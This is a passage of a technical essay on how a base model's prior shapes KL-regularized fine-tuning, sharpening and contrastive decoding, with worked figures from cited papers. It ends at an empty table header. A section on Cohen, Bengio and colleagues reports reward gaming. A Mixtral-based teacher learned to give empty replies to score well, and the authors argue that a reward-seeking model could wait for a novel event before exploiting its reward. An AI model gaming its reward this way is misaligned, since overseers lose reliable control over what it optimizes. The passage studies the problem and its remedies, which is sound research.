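Most rewards are not log probabilities of anything so well defined, and β is rarely 1. Fan calls the general case a generalized Bayes update and exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood". The formula for the optimum is a theorem, but calling the reward "evidence" is an interpretation that fits some rewards better than others.

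### The match with shallow fusion

Suppose the reward is a task model's log probability, so that r(y) = log p_task(y). Taking the logarithm of p\* and multiplying by β gives

β × log p\*(y) = log p_task(y) + β × log p_ref(y) − β × log Z

The last term is the same for every output, so the most probable output maximizes log p_task(y) + β × log p_ref(y). This is the shallow fusion score without a length reward, with β as the fusion weight λ.

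In the "call Maren" example, if the recognizer's scores of −1 for "Maren" and −3 for "Karen" are the rewards and the language model is the reference, the reward favors "Maren" by 2/β nats and the prior favors "Karen" by 5. The two names tie at β = 0.4, the same value as before.

A more extreme case arises in fine-tuning when the base model almost never gives the right answer. Suppose it gives the right answer with probability 0.001 and a wrong one with probability 0.999, and the right answer earns 1 more unit of reward. The prior favors the wrong answer by log(999), or about 6.9 nats, and the reward favors the right one by 1/β nats.

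| β | Advantage from the reward (nats) | Probability of the right answer at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 13% |
| 0.145 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 20 | over 99.99% |

With the same prior and reward, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 turns a model that is usually wrong into one that is nearly always right. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) checked this kind of prediction in a small simulation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. One good output had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the preferred output switches at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the simulation, it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

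If all correct wordings earn the same reward, the formula applies to their total probability, so 0.001 can be the sum over thousands of wordings. Because their rewards are equal, their relative probabilities stay exactly as they were in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that no value of β changes this. A common proof stays more probable than an equally correct but unusual one, much as the language model's probabilities determine the choice between "their" and "there", which sound the same.

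Their remedy resembles the density ratio method. For each good answer, they increase the reward by β times the gap between the answer's log probability and that of the most probable good answer. This cancels the prior among the good answers, so they are equally probable at the optimum. Answers below a quality threshold keep their ordinary reward.

β is usually small. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 common, and according to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), the default in a popular training library was 0.04. At 0.04, one unit of reward is worth 25 nats, enough to overcome a prior of about 1 in 70 billion. Judging by the formula alone, the prior should seldom outweigh a clear reward on a short answer. It is more likely to do so on a long one, because small preferences at each token add up.

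### Dividing the prior back out

The formula for the optimum also works in reverse. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward:

r(y) = β × log [p\*(y) / p_ref(y)] + β × log Z

The second term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so differences in reward depend only on the first. That term, the implicit reward, is β times the log ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. In the example at β = 0.1, the right answer's probability rose from 0.001 to 0.957, a gain of 6.86 nats in log probability, and the wrong answer's fell from 0.999 to 0.043, a loss of 3.14 nats. The two changes differ by 10 nats, and multiplying by 0.1 gives the difference in reward, which is 1.

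This is the same division as in the density ratio method, except that a speech engineer has to estimate the recognizer's prior. In fine-tuning, the prior is a saved model, so it doesn't need to be estimated. The division would be exact if training reached the optimum.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the implicit reward to avoid training a separate reward model. It uses the usual reward-model assumption that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Replacing r with the implicit reward makes Z cancel, so the model can learn directly from the comparisons.

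A model can have a good implicit reward and still produce bad output, because the implicit reward leaves out the prior, which still affects what the model writes. If training raises the probability of a right answer from one in a trillion to one in a billion and leaves the wrong answers unchanged, the log ratio ranks the right answer first, but the model will almost never write it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. After a one-billion-parameter model was trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes, its implicit reward ranked the valid route higher in 99.3 percent of new pairs, but the model generated no valid routes.

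The log ratio is also unreliable where both probabilities are tiny. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, applied it to two unrelated models, in effect to find the reward that would turn Google's Gemma into Meta's Llama. The raw ratio was large for junk tokens that neither model would write, so they had to weight each ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities. The residual language model's estimate had to be flattened before subtraction for much the same reason.

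### A reward is not a likelihood

The match with shallow fusion assumed that the reward is a log probability of the output. A checker's reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, is not a log probability. Its scale is arbitrary, and multiplying both the reward and β by ten leaves the optimum unchanged. We therefore can't tell whether a β of 0.1 is a strong or weak penalty without knowing the scale of the reward.

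A reward model trained on comparisons does have a natural scale, but it measures preference. A reward difference of 1 means that about 73 percent of raters' judgments would favor the higher-scoring answer. At β = 1, this difference multiplies that answer's odds against the other by about 2.7, and at β = 0.1, by about 22,000. A small β gives a mild preference the weight of near-certain evidence, so the result can resemble the output of an overconfident recognizer.

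The reward can also be wrong. Korbak and colleagues note that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and that training can exploit its errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists guarding against this as one purpose of the penalty, which keeps the chatbot near the kinds of text the reward model was trained on. The weight on the prior then depends partly on how much developers distrust the other model, as Wegmann and Gillick suggested for speech. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading offers little guidance on such settings, so developers have to tune β, as speech engineers tune λ.

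### Sampling instead of searching

A recognizer searches for the highest-scoring transcript, while a chatbot usually samples from its distribution. In the worked example at β = 0.2, a perfect search would always return the wrong answer, but sampling would give the right one 13 percent of the time. Someone who asked ten times would have about a three-in-four chance of seeing the right answer at least once.

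Sampling also makes the overall scale of the score matter. Multiplying the shallow fusion score by ten doesn't change which output wins, but the fine-tuning optimum divides that score by β, which controls both which output wins and how sharply probability concentrates on it. If "call Maren" and "call Karen" were the only options, a model at the optimum would write "Maren" 84 percent of the time at β = 0.3 and 27 percent at β = 0.5. Shallow fusion would always choose "Maren" at the first value and never at the second.

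This difference is smaller for tasks such as translation, where users may want only the best output. Even there, Korbak and colleagues see value in the full distribution, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most probable output is often poor, as with Chorowski and Jaitly's empty transcript.

### Optima that training doesn't reach

Everything so far describes the optimum, which a training run isn't guaranteed to reach. Nobody can list every possible response to compute Z, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, so practical algorithms learn from samples. Fan explicitly does not claim that these algorithms reach the optimum.

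In the usual set-up, the chatbot writes some answers, the reward function scores them, and an update makes the better ones more probable. An answer that the chatbot never writes earns no reward. If the right answer has probability 0.001, the chance of sampling it at least once is 0.8 percent with eight samples and 63 percent with a thousand. The optimum at β = 0.1 gives the right answer a probability of 96 percent, but a run that never samples it may leave its probability at 0.001.

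The equivalent in speech recognition is a correct transcript that beam search drops before it reaches the audio that supports it. In both cases the prior excludes the right answer before the system has compared the scores, so changing the prior's weight may not help. Lowering β moves the optimum closer to the right answer but doesn't put that answer among the first samples.

An alternative is to train the model to copy the reference model's own outputs, weighting each by exp(r/β). Fan shows that this reaches the same optimum with unlimited samples and a flexible enough model. At β = 0.1, a right answer would count about 22,000 times as much as a wrong one, but only if the reference model had produced it. Fan concludes that this method makes a first round of ordinary supervised training practically unavoidable.

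Some algorithms also aim at a different optimum. GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and scores them relative to one another, is one example. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, the distributions at which it settles don't combine reward and reference log-linearly. GX-Chen and colleagues add that GRPO may by accident estimate the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over the reference model's outputs instead of the trained model's. They derive the optimum for that reversed penalty:

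p(y) = β × p_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the worked example, this formula gives the right answer a probability of 90 percent at β = 0.1 and 80 percent at β = 0.2, where the ordinary penalty gave it only 13 percent.

This happens because the two penalties measure different things. Moving 80 percent of the probability to the right answer gives an ordinary penalty of 5.0 nats, because the model now mostly writes something the reference model almost never wrote. The reversed penalty is 1.6 nats, because the reference model's most likely answer still has 20 percent of the probability. At β = 0.2, the penalties subtract 1.0 and 0.32 units of reward, compared with a gain of about 0.8. So β corresponds to λ only for the ordinary penalty, and a β from one algorithm is a poor guide to the strength of the prior in another.

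### Counting the prior twice

Like shallow fusion, fine-tuning can double count a prior, because developers often build the reward model from the same model that serves as the reference, a practice Rafailov and colleagues describe.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, write down what happens if the reward contains some of the prior. Let the reward be the true quality of the answer plus α × log p_ref(y). The optimum becomes

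p\*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and multiplying by β, as before, gives the score r_true(y) + (β + α) × log p_ref(y). The effective fusion weight is therefore β + α, so the prior still has weight α if a developer lowers β to zero.

Even a small α can change which answer is more probable in the worked example. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.1, the effective weight is 0.15, just past the crossover of 0.145, and the probability of the right answer falls from 96 to 41 percent. If α is above 0.145, no value of β makes the right answer more probable than the wrong one.

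Zhang and colleagues considered the possibility that human raters may prefer text that sounds familiar. In 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, the answer that a base model considered more probable tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness, with an estimated α of 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula, because they refer to the average log probability per token and the formula uses the total. They do suggest that α is above zero before anyone has trained a reward model.

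The reward model can add its own bias. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models built on Gemma or Llama, using prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama-based models did so for words about achievement, such as "success". The log probabilities of the underlying pretrained models showed the same split.

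The researchers then trained reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training but then persisted. Roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, though Qwen still differed from the other two. A pair of reward models from another group had a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its biases too.

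Other, weaker evidence points the same way. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that most of the ten reward models it studied gave higher scores to more common English words, an effect that might carry over from pretraining. It called for research on how this effect interacts with the KL penalty.

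Christian and colleagues conclude that work on the penalty "addresses only half the problem", since the reward also carries biases from pretraining. Their experiments support this for the ranking of single words, but don't measure α or show how much of the bias reaches a finished chatbot. If the reward model and the reference model come from different families, the reward would add a second prior instead of repeating the first, which is closer to adding an outside language model to a speech recognizer.

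## When does the base model's prior defeat fine-tuning, and when does it give way?

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers, has no β. Its loss is the negative log probability of the examples, and the base model doesn't appear in it:

loss = −(sum over tokens of log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens))

The prior still influences the fine-tuned model, because training starts from the base model's weights and stops after a limited number of steps on limited data. How much of the prior remains depends on how far each step moves the model.

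### Eight updates or a thousand

Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.001, and training adjusts only its logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability. Each supervised update raises the logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. With a step size of 1, the token passes 50 percent after 8 updates. A token that starts at one in a million needs about 15. Stopping training early works like a stronger prior, since the token that started at 0.001 is still at 5 percent after 4 updates.

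Reinforcement learning is much slower here. The model learns from its own sampled answers, so a rare answer rarely contributes to an update. On average, the token's logit rises in proportion to p × (1 − p), where p is the token's current probability. The token that starts at 0.001 needs about 1,000 updates to pass 50 percent, and the one-in-a-million token needs about a million. Training time therefore grows with the inverse of the token's initial probability, rather than with its negative log (in nats) as in supervised fine-tuning.

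### Outside the training examples

This arithmetic covers only the fine-tuning examples. On unfamiliar inputs, a fine-tuned model may go back to what it did before fine-tuning. The speech LLMs that followed a spoken "please translate" in Kuang and colleagues' tests may have done this, since their language models had learned to follow instructions before they received any audio.

A less direct case comes from medicine. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained the same eight-billion-parameter base model in several ways, using example answers from GPT-5 Chat. They evaluated the resulting models on HealthBench, which grades free-form answers against criteria written by physicians, and on two multiple-choice tests.

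| Training | HealthBench | Medbullets | MMLU-Pro, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.1 | 30.7 | 41.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.4 | 49.7 | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 48.1 | 75.0 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 61.9 | 78.2 |
| HuatuoGPT-3's method | 65.4 | 64.0 | 81.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the MMLU-Pro score by 31 points but the HealthBench score by only 8, still far below GPT-5 Chat's own 51.9. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model copied the surface style of the examples and generalized poorly to new grading criteria. Reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 59.8 on HealthBench, so its size wasn't the limit. But that training partly rewarded meeting grading criteria much like HealthBench's, which favors reinforcement learning in the comparison. The researchers also didn't check whether the weak answers resembled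 the base model's, so the result is consistent with a persistent prior but doesn't prove there was one.

### Teaching a model what it would never write

The method in the last row skips supervised fine-tuning. For each question the model writes eight answers, and an answer from a stronger "teacher" model can replace one of them. Teacher answers alone aren't enough, because the usual algorithms still multiply the update for each teacher token by p, a problem Chen and colleagues call gradient starvation. Those algorithms also stop rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond a set ratio, here 1.28, so the incentive to raise a token from 0.001 ends at 0.00128 in one round.

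Their method makes two changes for teacher tokens below a probability floor of 0.1. It measures growth relative to the floor instead of the token's old probability, which raises the cap to 0.128. It also multiplies the update by 0.1/p, which cancels the factor p, so the model learns the token about as fast as in supervised fine-tuning. The floor has a similar purpose to the smoothing in IBM's early language models, but it changes the training update rather than the probability.

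Without the multiplication, the HealthBench score fell from 65.4 to 57.3. Removing the floor, which disables both changes, lowered it to 49.1, below the score with no teacher. Teacher answers can also become a second prior. The method drops a teacher answer once one of the model's own answers scores at least as well. When the researchers kept every teacher answer throughout training, the score was 52.7, close to the teacher's own score.

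A pilot experiment tested whether a KL penalty would block new knowledge. The question was "What is the most powerful medicine of 2026?", and the teacher's answer named a fictional drug, AHA-Medicine. With reinforcement learning and no teacher, the model never learned the name because it never wrote it. The table shows the results with teacher answers. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the drug's name. This mean was 0.09 percent before training.

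| Run | Updates needed to learn the fact | Probability per token at step 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, no KL term | 7 | 98.8% |
| With a KL penalty in the reward | 7 | – |
| With a KL term in the loss | 8 | – |
| With both KL terms | 8 | 96.0% |
| No KL term, without the multiplication by 0.1/p | not within 100 | 0.1% |
| No KL term, without the floor | not within 100 | – |

The KL penalties delayed learning by at most one update. The runs that failed had no KL penalty, so the prior prevented learning through the model's starting probabilities alone. The formula for the optimum also implies that the penalties, with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01, would make little difference. The reward of 0.5 for learning the fact, divided by the larger coefficient, is 50 nats, while the name started only about 7 nats short per token. A much larger coefficient could have given a different result, and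 the pilot covers only one invented fact.

The run without the multiplication also moved further from the reference model, with an average estimated KL divergence of 0.097 over the first eight steps, compared with 0.022 for the full method. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned what its developers wanted.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

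If a model learns only from answers it already writes, reinforcement learning may do no more than make it surer of them. Researchers call this sharpening. In its simplest form, it raises each output's probability to a power α above 1 and rescales:

p_sharp(y) ∝ p_base(y)^α

The main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites 2025 studies, including one by Yue and colleagues, in which training with right-or-wrong rewards improved pass@1 while pass@k got worse for large k, sometimes falling below the base model's.

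Suppose a base model solves one problem 50 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 99 and 0.1 percent. The average chance of a correct answer rises from 25.5 to 49.6 percent for someone who asks once (pass@1), but the average chance of getting at least one correct answer falls from 96 to 61 percent for someone who can check 256 answers (pass@256).

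Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared sharpening and task rewards directly. In one kind of run, the reward was 1 for a correct answer. In another, it was the answer's log probability under the starting model, with no information about correctness. They also tried two ways of sharpening without training: beam search, and power sampling, which draws samples approximately from the sharpened distribution. These are the percentages of math problems that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved in one try:

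| Method | Math-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.3 | 23.0 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 24.6 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 65.8 | 30.7 |
| Trained to sharpen, stopped early | 63.5 | 25.2 |
| Trained to sharpen, final | 19.6 | 10.4 |
| Trained on the task reward, final | 66.9 | 27.2 |

On these tests, sharpening without training did about as well as task-reward training. Training the model to sharpen eventually ruined it, because log probabilities favor short outputs, as with Chorowski and Jaitly's empty transcript. When Mittal and colleagues scored outputs of a fixed length instead, the model finished at 60.0 percent on Math-500.

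The two approaches gave different results on harder problems. With the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct on recent competition problems, beam search and power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling, while training on the task reward did best and also improved pass@k over the starting model.

Difficulty seems to matter because sharpening and a task reward both favor the right answer when the starting model is usually right, but can favor different answers when it is usually wrong. For example, if the right answer has probability 0.001 and a single wrong one has 0.999, sharpening with α = 4 reduces the right answer's probability to about one in a trillion, while the reward-trained optimum at β = 0.1 raises it to 96 percent.

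Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, also found no loss of coverage. When they trained a 0.76-billion-parameter base model on math with reinforcement learning, its pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 6.5 to 16.8 percent and its pass@256 from 70.2 to 78.2 percent. Their algorithm, MaxRL, gives each correct answer more weight when the model rarely solves the problem. Loss of coverage depends partly on the algorithm. With a small share of general text in both runs, MaxRL had a slightly lower average pass@1 than the older REINFORCE algorithm on two math tests (24.0 against 24.8 percent) but a higher pass@32 (69.6 against 67.7 percent).

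Both studies used small models, and Mittal and colleagues started from models that had already been instruction-tuned. A higher pass@k also doesn't prove a new ability, because a problem that the base model solves once in a million tries will almost always count as unsolved at k = 256. The claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's preferences is too strong, because a reward can reverse how that model ranks answers. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that, without outside examples, training depends on correct answers the model already writes occasionally.

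### What right-or-wrong rewards leave undecided

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and there is no KL penalty, any model that always answers correctly is optimal. Its average reward is 1 whether it repeats one memorized solution or writes thousands of different ones. Dymetman points out that training with this reward does not favor variety.

A KL penalty breaks the tie between fully correct models. As its weight β shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and its correct ones kept in their original proportions. This is the fully correct model closest to the base model. When β is exactly zero, every fully correct model is optimal again.

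The share of correct answers at the optimum, μ, depends on both β and the base model's own share, A:

β = 1 / (log[μ / (1 − μ)] + log[(1 − A) / A])

To reach 90 percent correct, β has to be 0.11 if the base model is right 0.1 percent of the time, 0.23 if it is right 10 percent of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. A fixed β therefore lets the prior influence some problems more than others, much as a fixed fusion weight suits some recordings and not others.

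In practice, training may not get close to the filtered model. Dymetman tested this with a toy language of three-symbol sequences, drawn from three symbols, in which a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The trained model could use only the middle symbol to choose the last one, so it could not represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, it put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol three times. At β = 0.1, it put 97 percent on one of the nine correct sequences. Other parameter settings of the same model were much closer to the filtered model, but they produced more incorrect sequences, which training penalizes most when β is low.

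Gradient ascent collapsed at low β even when the model being trained could represent the filtered model exactly, though starting from a solution found at a moderate β helped. A large language model is far more flexible than this toy model, so the example shows how collapse can happen but not how often it does. Dymetman favors penalties that encourage covering all the correct answers, and coauthored one such method.

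### Why developers drop the KL penalty, and what they lose

Mittal and colleagues cite MiniMax-M1 and Magistral among the projects that reported better results without a KL penalty. HuatuoGPT-3's main training also had none, while DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Cursor's Composer 2 kept one. The usual argument for dropping the penalty is that long chains of reasoning may have to differ greatly from anything the base model would write, and the penalty discourages that difference whether or not it is useful. Mittal and colleagues associate the penalty mainly with tasks that have no objective check, where a model can more easily exploit flaws in the reward.

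Developers who drop the KL penalty lose a safeguard against collapse. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama on dialogue and on programming. The reward leveled off early with a KL penalty, but without one it rose at first and then fell suddenly as the model moved sharply away from the reference. This happened even on programming, where tests check the answer, so a checkable reward doesn't guarantee stability. But collapse isn't inevitable, since the task-reward runs of Mittal and colleagues stayed stable for 500 to 1,000 steps without a penalty.

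Ma and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with corrections from the reference model, which changes each answer as little as possible. The trained model learns from a corrected answer only if that answer earns a higher reward than the original. Good answers come back unchanged, so the constraint barely affects them. In the paper's tests, the reward kept rising without a collapse.

The other loss is forgetting. In October 2026, Song and colleagues compared a KL penalty with a simpler remedy, continuing to mix in some text of the kind the model had learned from earlier. The table gives pass@1 on math and programming tests, accuracy on science questions (SciQ), and the change in loss on held-out general text, in nats per token (negative is better).

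| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | SciQ | MBPP+ (programming) | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.5 | 17.8 | 51.0 | 21.1 | 0 |
| Math only | 16.8 | 32.7 | 50.2 | 25.4 | +0.074 |
| With 0.5% earlier data | 16.8 | 31.7 | 62.0 | 21.1 | −0.087 |
| With 5% earlier data | 16.9 | 30.8 | 65.1 | 21.0 | −0.147 |

Mixing hardly hurt math performance and improved general knowledge, but it erased the programming gain that math training alone had brought. Stopping the mixing halfway through training recovered some of that gain. A stronger KL penalty also reduced the damage to the held-out loss, but the strongest penalty substantially lowered math scores, and no setting matched mixing overall.

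The comparison somewhat favors mixing, because the added text teaches the model new things, while a KL penalty can at best preserve what it already had. The penalty probably protects so little because it compares the two models only on the trained model's answers to the training prompts. When those prompts are all math problems, the penalty has no direct effect on how the model answers a biology question.

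### When the prior is too weak to restrain the reward

Developers also rely on the KL penalty to keep a model from exploiting a faulty reward. They reason that if people would never do something, a base model that imitates people will give it a tiny probability, and the penalty for doing it will outweigh the reward. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this safeguard fails when the base model is only a learned imitation.

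If the probability that people do something is exactly zero, a model that does it has an infinite KL divergence from them. But an imitator trained on limited data can't rule the act out. If the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand, a model that does it every time has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator.

The full argument concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter hypotheses more weight. For any hypothesis that fits the data, there is a second in which people behave the same way until some event that has never happened before, and from then on do whatever maximizes the reward. Both have made identical predictions so far, so past data can't distinguish them. The second is less probable only because its description is longer, and each extra bit lowers its log probability by at most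 0.69 nats. A switch that takes 30 extra bits to describe would lower it by at most about 21 nats.

A reward-seeking model can wait for such an event and then act on the second hypothesis. The penalty applies only once, however long the model continues. More training data helps very little, because new simple events keep occurring. "Maximize the reward" is also a short description, so the imitator is especially slow to rule it out.

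Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The trained model played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The reward was another model's score of how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers set a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation, instead of using a penalty.

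With 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and each empty reply counted as neutral, earning half the maximum reward. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it gave empty replies only some of the time. The first few replies used most of the nats, and staying silent after that used few. A likely reason is that language models assign high probability to continued repetition, as when speech LLMs get stuck in loops. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it chose the untrained Mixtral over the 20-nat teacher 88.7 percent of the time.

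A limit of 10 nats on total divergence from the base model seems strict because it corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the fine-tuned model moved further from real teachers than from the base model's imitation of them. When conversations were longer but the total limit was the same, the model was silent at least as often, even though its divergence per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to track total divergence.

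This is good evidence that a KL limit can still allow simple, unwanted behavior, but it shows less than the theorem claims. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the experiment didn't show that reward-maximizing strategies are simple in general. The reward was also easy to exploit.

Low probability protects best against behavior that is rewarded only when complete. A model has to find a strategy before it can exploit it, and the AHA-Medicine pilot suggests that training often fails to find outputs with tiny probabilities. But that pilot gave no reward until the model had the whole fact, whereas each silent reply in the Mixtral experiment earned some reward, so the model could learn the strategy gradually.

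Other work finds that a penalty doesn't always contain reward errors. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who trained models on a simplified reward and measured the result with a more reliable one. As the models moved away from the base model, the more reliable reward rose and then fell, even at moderate KL divergences. Limiting total variation distance instead, which adds up the differences in probability, doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that under this limit only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the base model copies people perfectly.

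The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of the most probable hypotheses about human behavior and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0, the imitator assigns it 0. As long as the set contains the correct hypothesis, the imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the people do, so a limit on KL divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people themselves.

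These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. In theory, these requests become rare over time, but nobody knows how to build the imitator for a large language model. A group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a failure could be catastrophic, because the group might leave out the hypothesis that matters.

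## Can a language model's own prior be subtracted when it writes?

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change how it picks tokens, with a subtraction much like the one speech engineers apply to recognizers. The program runs the model twice at each step, once with the evidence and once without it, and combines the results:

score(token) = log P(token | text, evidence) + α × [log P(token | text, evidence) − log P(token | text)]

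The evidence might be a document, an image or a recording. The parameter α sets the strength of the correction, and when it is zero, the model writes as usual. The bracketed term is the same log ratio that Sailor and colleagues used to measure reliance on the audio.

Bayes' rule shows what the formula does to the prior. The first term equals the log prior plus the log likelihood of the evidence, apart from a constant. Substituting this into the formula gives

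score(token) = log prior + (1 + α) × log likelihood + constant

The formula therefore keeps the prior, counting it once and the evidence 1 + α times. At α = 1, the prior gets half as much weight as the evidence. The prior disappears only if the score is the bracketed term alone. All this assumes that the model's prior is the same in the runs with and without evidence.

Methods differ mainly in what "without" means:

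| Method | First run | Second run, subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information scoring | Answer after the question | Answer after a generic phrase |
| Contrastive decoding | Large model | Small model |
| Context-aware decoding | Question and document | Question alone |
| Image contrasts | Clear image | Blurred or missing image |
| Whisper-CD | Clean audio | Noisy, silent and shifted audio |
| Proxy tuning | Small tuned model | Same small model, untuned |

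The first two methods use only the bracket. Proxy tuning adds the bracket to the score of a third, larger model.

### Scoring the answers to a question

The probability a model gives an answer depends on the answer's wording as well as its meaning. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) uses the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but much of the model's probability goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. As a result, "whirlpool bath" can get less probability than a common but wrong option such as "cup".

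Their remedy is to rank the options by pointwise mutual information:

score(answer) = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | generic phrase)

For a question that begins "The bar closed because", the generic phrase is "because". Using no text before the answer would come closer to a pure prior, but the estimates then varied wildly.

By Bayes' rule, this score ranks answers by how probable each makes the question, so an answer's wording should matter less. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, although both are good reasons for a bar to close. When the researchers reversed the order and scored "the bar closed" after each reason, both scores were about −12.

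These are the percentages of questions that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly under three ways of choosing:

| Test | Highest probability | Highest average per token | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
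| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

The last two rows show the loss from subtracting the prior without replacing it. In HellaSwag, a computer wrote the wrong continuations, and many are strange in any context. A model can reject these using its prior alone, but the subtraction removes that information. In ARC Easy, the right answer is often a stock phrase, so a preference for common phrases helps.

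### Subtracting a weaker model

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, used the bracket to write whole passages. Both of their models receive the same prompt, so "without" here means without the large model's abilities:

score(token) = log P_large(token | text) − log P_small(token | text)

Small models repeat themselves and wander off topic more than large ones do, so subtracting a small model's scores from a large model's should penalize those habits and reward what only the large model has learned. In one example, the large model gave repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" a higher probability than "1961", a correct continuation with a probability of only 0.1. After the subtraction, "1961" had the highest score.

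Li and colleagues tested contrastive decoding on news, Wikipedia and stories, with models such as the 13-billion-parameter OPT and its 125-million-parameter version. Raters chose its text as the more coherent 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens. But contrastive decoding also searched for the best-scoring text instead of sampling. Li and colleagues list this search as one reason for the gain in coherence, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the subtraction.

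The subtracted model also has to make errors similar to the large model's. Text got worse when the researchers replaced the small model with one built from counts of short word sequences, because its errors were too different. In speech recognition, by contrast, Zheng and colleagues found that a model based on counts of token pairs worked about as well as a full language model.

### When an absurd token has the largest ratio

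A ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. In the same example, the large model gave the token "NetMessage", which makes no sense there, a probability of 3 in a billion, about 37,000 times the small model's 8 in 100 trillion. "NetMessage" therefore had a better score than "1961" or "Hawaii".

The opposite error occurs when the choice is easy. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the log ratio of the two probabilities was close to zero. Bad continuations had higher log ratios, even though "unicorn" was clearly right.

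Li and colleagues fixed both problems by restricting the choice of tokens before comparing ratios. Their plausibility restriction keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model. If the large model gives one token almost all the probability, only that token is left and the subtraction has no effect.

Suppose a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and a user asks a model how many times Argentina has won. The model learned from older text, so its prior favors "two".

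| Token | With document | Without document | Log ratio | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
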